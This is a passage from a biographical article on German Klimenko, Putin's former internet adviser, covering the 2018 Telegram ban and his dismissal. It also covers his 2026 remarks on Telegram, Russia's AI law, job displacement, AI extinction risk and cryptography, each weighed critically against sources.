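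His claim of readiness was strongest for the state's own networks. Defense One's *Russia Could Disconnect from the Internet. Yes, the Entire Country* (2018) traced it to a two-year-old project to let the armed forces rely on internal networks alone in wartime. A closed network would let officials keep exchanging documents, but it would not help a Moscow shop whose website loads its payment page from a server in Ireland. In *Who Was German Klimenko and What Does His Dismissal Mean*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Pigman called the claim "lofty" and wrote that the Presidential Administration ignored it. Russia's Security Council was known to have discussed a cut-off only once, in September 2014, long before Klimenko arrived.

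### The blocking of Telegram

In April 2018 Roskomnadzor asked a Moscow court to ban Telegram for refusing to give the security services the keys to private conversations. The same day, Klimenko advised users to move to ICQ, an older messenger that he called "in no way inferior to Telegram for the average user". A month later the newspaper Novaya Gazeta argued that ICQ was the easiest of all messengers for Russian intelligence to access.

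The court granted the ban, and on Monday 16 April Roskomnadzor began to block IP addresses, the numbers computers use to find each other on the internet. This method is crude because a service can rent new addresses from a hosting company whose other customers use the neighbouring ones. If a messenger moves to ten addresses in a range of 65,536 and the regulator blocks the whole range, the block stops the messenger until it moves again, but also cuts off every shop, bank and game on the other 65,526 addresses.

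Within days Roskomnadzor had blocked millions of addresses. Hundreds of unrelated websites and Viber, a Telegram rival, had problems, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin’s Internet Adviser Wants Regulator to Apologize for Russia’s Telegram Ban* (2018). Telegram kept working for many people. Klimenko predicted that it would soon be "useful to nobody" because officials and journalists were leaving. But the news site RBC found at least six members of parliament, Kremlin officials and cabinet members on the app after the ban, and Meduza cited evidence that Telegram's Russian audience had grown.

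On 18 April Klimenko told NTV that it "would be reasonable for Roskomnadzor to apologize over this complicated story", and that he hoped the agency would be more careful in future. Meduza's *A Putin advisor says Russia’s federal censor should apologize for business disruptions* reported that he wanted the apology to go to the technology companies and online businesses whose services the blocking had disrupted. He was not objecting to the ban, and he had no power to make the agency change course. Roskomnadzor denied causing any collateral damage, and the Kremlin's press secretary, Dmitry Peskov, defended the agency, saying that enforcing the law took time.

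### Dismissal

Putin dismissed Klimenko on 13 June 2018, a few weeks into a new presidential term. RFE/RL's *Putin Fires Internet Adviser, Retains Other Key Aides In Kremlin Personnel Shuffle* reported that the order gave no reason and that Klimenko thanked the president on Facebook. Putin kept almost everyone else. He had said the week before that even excellent newcomers would need at least two years to carry out his agenda, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Reappoints Administration, Retaining Kremlin’s Core* (2018).

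Pertsev (2018) noted in *Expect No Changes From Russia’s New Presidential Administration* that Putin had abolished the post of internet adviser, and added that Roskomnadzor had "long called the shots anyhow". Digital policy went to Dmitry Peskov, a special representative for digital development who shares a name with Putin's press secretary.

Accounts differ on whether Klimenko met Putin only once while in office, as is often claimed. Pigman wrote of a single one-on-one meeting, citing unnamed news outlets, while Pertsev wrote that the two met "a handful of times". Both could be true if Klimenko had one private conversation with the president and saw him a few more times with others present. Either way, he had very little access for a presidential adviser.

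Meduza and Pigman judged Klimenko differently because Meduza looked mainly at what he said and Pigman at what he changed. Meduza's ironic list of his "accomplishments" consists mostly of statements. In one, he defended the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" that American officials accused of interfering in US politics, saying its staff were just "expressing their opinions". The list also mentions the July 2017 law against anonymous use of messengers. Klimenko had called for something similar, but Meduza gave no evidence that he helped write the law.

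Pigman considered Klimenko's accomplishments "meager" and his appointment perhaps largely symbolic. The main controls on the Runet were in place before he arrived, and he never built a team or much influence inside the Kremlin. This is the more convincing account of his power, though a little harsh, since it leaves out telemedicine and the tax on digital services. Pigman also warned against expecting controls to loosen after Klimenko left. In the month of his dismissal, members of parliament voted to let the state fine VPN services that gave access to banned websites.

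## The Digital Economy Development Fund and comment on AI, 2018–2026

After his dismissal, Klimenko taught, ran for parliament and kept some of his businesses. In 2018 he became a senior lecturer in information and internet technologies at Sechenov University, a large medical university in Moscow. His qualifications were in software and economics, but he had worked on telemedicine at the Kremlin.

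In 2021 he stood for the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on the list of the Russian Party of Freedom and Justice. The journalist Maxim Shevchenko led the list. The party won less than 1% of the vote, short of the 5% needed to take seats from its list.

Two of Klimenko's oldest firms still operate. In 2023 he again became the owner of RK-Audit, the audit firm he had founded in 1995, which belonged to his mother in 2016. In 2024 he held 20% of the legal agency he had founded in 1996. LiveInternet's ownership is less clear, since he passed some of his internet assets to his son when he joined the Kremlin. RuNews24.ru, a Russian news site, still called him its owner in August 2026, though that description may be out of date. His counters are still in use, including on two news sites that published his opinions in summer 2026. Вести.Ру's *Эксперт объяснил, что грозит Telegram после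 признания Дурова экстремистом*, a 2026 article on state television's news site (Vesti.ru), carries LiveInternet's code, and the business news site BFM.ru uses Top.Mail.Ru, the descendant of List.ru.

### The fund

Russian media now often introduce Klimenko as chairman of the council of the Digital Economy Development Fund (FRTsE). Public information about the fund is scarce, and the articles that give him this title do not mention when he took the post, who founded the fund, who pays for it or what it does. In July 2026 Vesti.ru got the fund's abbreviation wrong in a sub-heading.

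Klimenko's fund is separate from two better documented organisations with similar names, and their budgets and powers don't show what he controls. RFRIT, a state fund in the group of the development corporation VEB.RF, runs state support for the IT industry, according to spbtech.ru's *Russian Information Technology Development Fund (RFRIT)*. The non-profit АНО «Цифровая экономика» (Digital Economy) decided at a board meeting to collect businesses' views on digital policy and present them to the state every quarter. This is close to what the IRI did when Klimenko led it, so the two are easy to confuse.

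In his 2026 interviews on Telegram and AI, Klimenko spoke for himself and cited none of the fund's projects or research, though the fund may do useful work. Several outlets did not mention the fund and called him a former presidential adviser, a job he had lost eight years earlier. Journalists probably still call him more because of that job than because of his role at the fund.

His critics also remember him mainly for his time in the Kremlin. The Anti-Corruption Foundation, which Alexei Navalny founded, includes him on a list that is reproduced in the OpenSanctions database. His entry describes him as a supporter of state censorship and of isolating the Russian internet. Being on the foundation's list does not mean that any government has sanctioned him.

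### Telegram and Max

By mid-2026 the Russian authorities had slowed Telegram down and were promoting Max, a messenger from VK, as the national alternative. Companies followed their customers and began publishing more on Max and on VK's social network, VKontakte, according to Ведомости's *Бренды начали уходить в Max и во «В контакте» после замедления Telegram* (2026). In 2016 Klimenko had predicted that "all our websites" would win if Russia closed its virtual borders, but much of the gain from Telegram's slowdown seems to have gone to one company, VK.

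According to the Ukrainian business site Ekonomichna Pravda, in July app stores removed Max, and some members of the Duma proposed unblocking Telegram because people near the front were having more trouble communicating and receiving warnings of attacks. On 28 July Klimenko said that, barring a miracle, Telegram would stay blocked at least until the end of the "special military operation", the official Russian name for the war in Ukraine. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper, reported that he saw Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, as more of an obstacle than the service itself. Klimenko said Durov had to cooperate with the French authorities, could not cooperate with Russia as well, and would have to choose.

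This treats the two sides' demands as similar. Kolomychenko (2026) disagrees in *Russia and the West Want Different Things From Telegram’s Durov*, arguing that France and Australia are trying to establish messaging apps' legal obligations, while Russia wants "total subordination". If so, Durov could obey a French court in a criminal case without accepting Moscow's demands, and Moscow is partly responsible for the choice Klimenko described.

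Two days after Klimenko's remarks, Russia's financial monitoring agency, Rosfinmonitoring, put Durov on its list of terrorists and extremists. The FSB had charged him with assisting terrorist activity. Durov said the real reason was that he had refused Russian demands for "mass surveillance and censorship", according to 15min's *Pavelas Durovas sako, kad Rusija paskelbė jį teroristu*.

Klimenko then warned that Russia could ban Telegram as extremist, as it has banned Meta, the owner of Facebook. He argued that there was a "continuing crime" as long as Durov ran the company, but that the authorities might have no complaint against the messenger if Durov publicly gave up control. He added that if Russia declared Telegram extremist, users who sent money through it, for example to public channels, might face charges of financing extremism. Rosfinmonitoring took a milder position for the time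 being, saying that people could keep using Telegram and that buying its paid subscription was not an offence.

On 3 August Klimenko described Durov as sincere but blind to the harm his service does to others. He recalled asking Durov about drug dealers who hide packages for buyers to collect, and said the technology prevents anyone from reaching the person who hides the package. Durov had answered that law enforcement should work better. Klimenko called this libertarianism taken to its extreme, in an interview reported in *Герман Клименко объяснил «либертарианством» бездействие Павла Дурова в отношении Telegram* (2026) by Говорит Москва (Govorit Moskva), a Moscow talk radio station on which he often appears. He has a point that the victims of the drug trade also have interests. But he did not address Durov's older objection that access given to the police would not stay with the police.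 That objection is stronger when the state seeking access has just put the service's owner on a terrorist list.

Klimenko's aims have changed little since 2016, when he said Telegram would cooperate or close. On 13 April 2018 he called the court's ban "a good lesson for everyone". But he now expects less from blocking. In 2018 he predicted that Telegram would soon be useful to nobody. In Говорит Москва's *Герман Клименко предрёк ужесточение ограничений в отношении Telegram* (2026), he said that Roskomnadzor would keep tightening the restrictions but could not suppress such services completely. He cited China and Iran, where the state can restrict a great deal but eventually reaches a limit, and said he could not imagine a system administrator who would tolerate having no connection.

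State television's conduct supported him. In mid-September, six weeks after Durov's listing, Vesti.ru was still inviting readers to follow it on Telegram as well as Max.

By 19 August he had also criticised Durov on commercial grounds, saying that he had fallen behind because Telegram was "just a messenger" in the age of artificial intelligence, and that constant publicity from confrontation was no substitute for new products. He suggested that Telegram might build a hosting service based on cryptocurrency technology, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Клименко допустил возможность создания криптохостинга на платформе домена Telegram* (2026). VK had closed ICQ, which Klimenko recommended in 2018, in 2024.

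### The AI law

The Duma quickly passed a framework law on artificial intelligence in early July 2026, with no amendments at the second reading. A framework law sets general rules and leaves much of the detail to later regulations. People in the creative professions complained about it, and some critics feared it would hand the market to Yandex and Sber, the state-controlled bank that is also one of Russia's main AI developers.

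Klimenko rejected the second charge in an interview with BFM.ru on 9 July. He said that large companies would get only critical infrastructure and that everyone else had got everything they wanted. He also joked that Russia would have no "state artificial intelligence called Max". He seemed to be conceding that Max is effectively a state messenger, and promising that officials will not pick a single AI product and push everyone towards it.

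How reassuring this is depends on what counts as critical infrastructure. Russia's law on the security of critical information infrastructure, which Putin signed in July 2017 when Klimenko was his adviser, covers healthcare, science, transport, communications, energy, banking and several heavy industries. If the AI law uses the term the same way, "only" critical infrastructure could include hospitals, banks and phone companies, which are among Russia's biggest buyers of software. A small developer might then be free to sell a chatbot to a furniture shop but not a diagnostic system to a hospital. If the term covers only a few sensitive systems, such as power grid controls, his description is fair.

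A law can also leave the AI market open to everyone without producing much competition, because training large models takes computing power and data, and Yandex and Sber have more of both than a start-up does. Klimenko had described the general problem in 2016, when he said that business "always seeks a monopoly".

### Search engines, freelancers and teachers

In August 2026 Klimenko argued that the familiar internet was coming to an end. He said AI was becoming the place where people start and was taking over routine work they used to do on separate sites. According to VSE42.RU, a Siberian news site that retold his remarks from Pravda.Ru, search engines were losing traffic because a finished answer is easier to use than a page of links. The site also said that the question-and-answer sites Stack Overflow and Quora and the picture library Shutterstock were losing their audience because people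 generate code and images themselves. It added that customers were getting texts and programs from AI instead of freelancers, and that AI was also replacing translators, answering email, filling in calendars and guiding shoppers on online marketplaces. Klimenko did not expect the old services to disappear completely.

His own trade is at risk too, since a web counter records only the pages that browsers load. If Anna asks an AI system which boiler to buy, and it answers using text collected from five shops and review sites, her browser opens none of them. The five counters record nothing, and no site can show her an advertisement. MediaMetrics has the same weakness, because a reader who gets a news summary from an AI system does not click a link on a social network. Klimenko therefore had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this trend, which makes the forecast a little more credible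 than some of his earlier ones. In 2016 he had wanted to protect Yandex from Google, but the AI systems he described ten years later compete with both companies.

He was more speculative about schools. He said an AI built specifically to teach children would do the job much better than ordinary teachers. Monavista's 25 August account of the interview includes no evidence from him for this. His claim may hold for explaining material but not for the rest of a teacher's job. An AI tutor could plausibly explain fractions to each of thirty pupils at that pupil's own speed, which no teacher can do. But a teacher also keeps the pupils in the room, notices when one of them has stopped eating lunch, and gets a bored twelve-year-old to do the exercise.

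In the same interview he said that AI had made or helped to make 30% of the top pieces of music and had produced almost half of all fantasy novels. He gave no source for either figure. The first is hard to test because "helped to make" could mean anything from writing a song to cleaning up a recording. He added that AI raised questions about whether creativity exists, and mentioned the view that there is no creativity and all people are "mechanical".

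### Peasants, locomotives and cars

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most powerful AI models. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, Говорит Москва reported. Two days later Klimenko told the station that there was always some chance that AI would destroy humanity, but that humanity was far more likely to burn in "atomic fire". He said that people who had "gone mad" had also opposed developing atomic weapons. He added that he and his listeners cared about AI greeting them politely, telling them about their health and solving schoolchildren's exercises.

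He gave his fullest argument the next day, in an interview with Вести.Ру. He said AI was "for now" quite safe and brought only benefits. He saw the risks as mainly to investors, because nobody knew how far the technology would develop or whether the money would pay off. He found the idea that AI might suddenly go mad and finish humanity off rather far-fetched, and thought it mostly showed how much people admired AI. He compared humanity to peasants in a film clip who cross themselves as a locomotive goes past. By contrast, the same site had reported the day before that former president Dmitry Medvedev thought the world had to hope for AI's mercy.

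Klimenko ranked the risk from AI below that of nuclear war but gave no probability for either. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 500 chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone and a 1 in 5,000 chance that AI does so. He would then be right that nuclear war is far likelier. But with about eight billion people alive, the risk from AI would still amount to 1.6 million expected deaths a year, more than the million annual road deaths he cited. A risk can therefore be much smaller than that of nuclear war and still be very large. Governments also signed treaties to limit nuclear tests and arsenals rather than dismiss the people who worried about nuclear weapons as mad.

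The two risks also overlap. Klimenko said the use of AI in combat was visibly changing the whole strategy of warfare. AI could make the "atomic fire" more likely if it changes how nuclear powers fight, for example by leaving commanders less time to decide.

The locomotive is a poor comparison because the peasants had not built it, whereas the men asking for a slower pace in September ran the companies that make the most powerful models. Klimenko said that "we" do not understand how AI works. This is partly true of its makers as well, but the engineers who designed locomotives understood how they worked.

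He also compared AI to cars. When cars appeared, he said, many people probably thought that horse-drawn trams worked well enough. If people had been told that cars would one day kill 20,000 people a year in Russia and a million worldwide, they might have refused them, yet people now use cars without much worry. AI, he said, had caused nowhere near as many deaths.

Road deaths, however, are a known harm that recurs every year. A government can count them, require seat belts, and try another measure if the number does not fall, but nobody could try again after an extinction. The example also works against his conclusion, because early cars had killed very few people and their record gave no warning of the later toll. AI's record in 2026, even if it is as good as he says, is no better as a forecast.

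Klimenko could make a reasonable reply. Nobody has statistics on extinction by AI, so every estimate is a matter of judgement, and some of the most prominent warnings come from executives who benefit when people think their products are powerful enough to end the world. Nuclear arsenals already exist, Russia was fighting a war in Europe while he spoke, and people can worry about only so many things at once. He also kept saying "for now", so he could change his mind if AI began to do serious damage. The strength of this reply depends mostly on how the danger would develop. People can wait for evidence and then act if AI causes small disasters before large ones, as cars did, but waiting is a bad plan if the first unmistakable evidence is the catastrophe itself. Klimenko gave no reason to expect the small disasters to come first.

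His claim that the risk falls mainly on investors is weaker, even leaving extinction aside. A month earlier he had listed freelancers and translators among those AI was replacing. In September he called AI "a pure blessing" for him personally, because it had removed an endless amount of empty work and had not taken his job. Other people had presumably been paid to do some of that work.

### Cryptography and the year 2000

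Klimenko sounded more concerned on 7 December, when he said that the world was in an industrial revolution and that AI's solutions to real mathematical problems connected with cryptography impressed him more than its replacement of programmers. Some people were predicting the collapse of current cryptography. He advised "healthy scepticism" and compared the situation to the year-2000 problem, a real problem that people had solved. He expected a great deal of difficult work but no cataclysm, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Клименко призвал не ждать катаклизмов в сфере IT в следующем году* (2026).

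The year-2000 problem arose because many programs stored a year as two digits. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would get 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999 but 0 − 60 = −60 in 2000. Programmers knew the cause and the exact date it would matter, and they spent years correcting the code. Their work was largely why no disaster occurred, so the comparison is less complacent than it may sound.

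Replacing weak cryptography, like preparing for the year 2000, means finding and changing old code in a huge number of systems. But the year 2000 was a fixed deadline, whereas an attacker who discovers a weakness can exploit it immediately and secretly. Repairs also come too late for some data. If someone recorded a bank's encrypted messages in 2025 and learns to break the cipher in 2027, the bank cannot protect those messages by changing its software in 2026.

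Yuri Maksimov, a co-founder of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, was much more alarmed. He said a "digital collapse" could begin as early as February or March, and proposed building a "Noah's ark" and preparing a disaster plan. Security companies benefit when their customers are frightened, so his forecast deserves some of Klimenko's scepticism. But similar preparation got the world through the Y2K bug.
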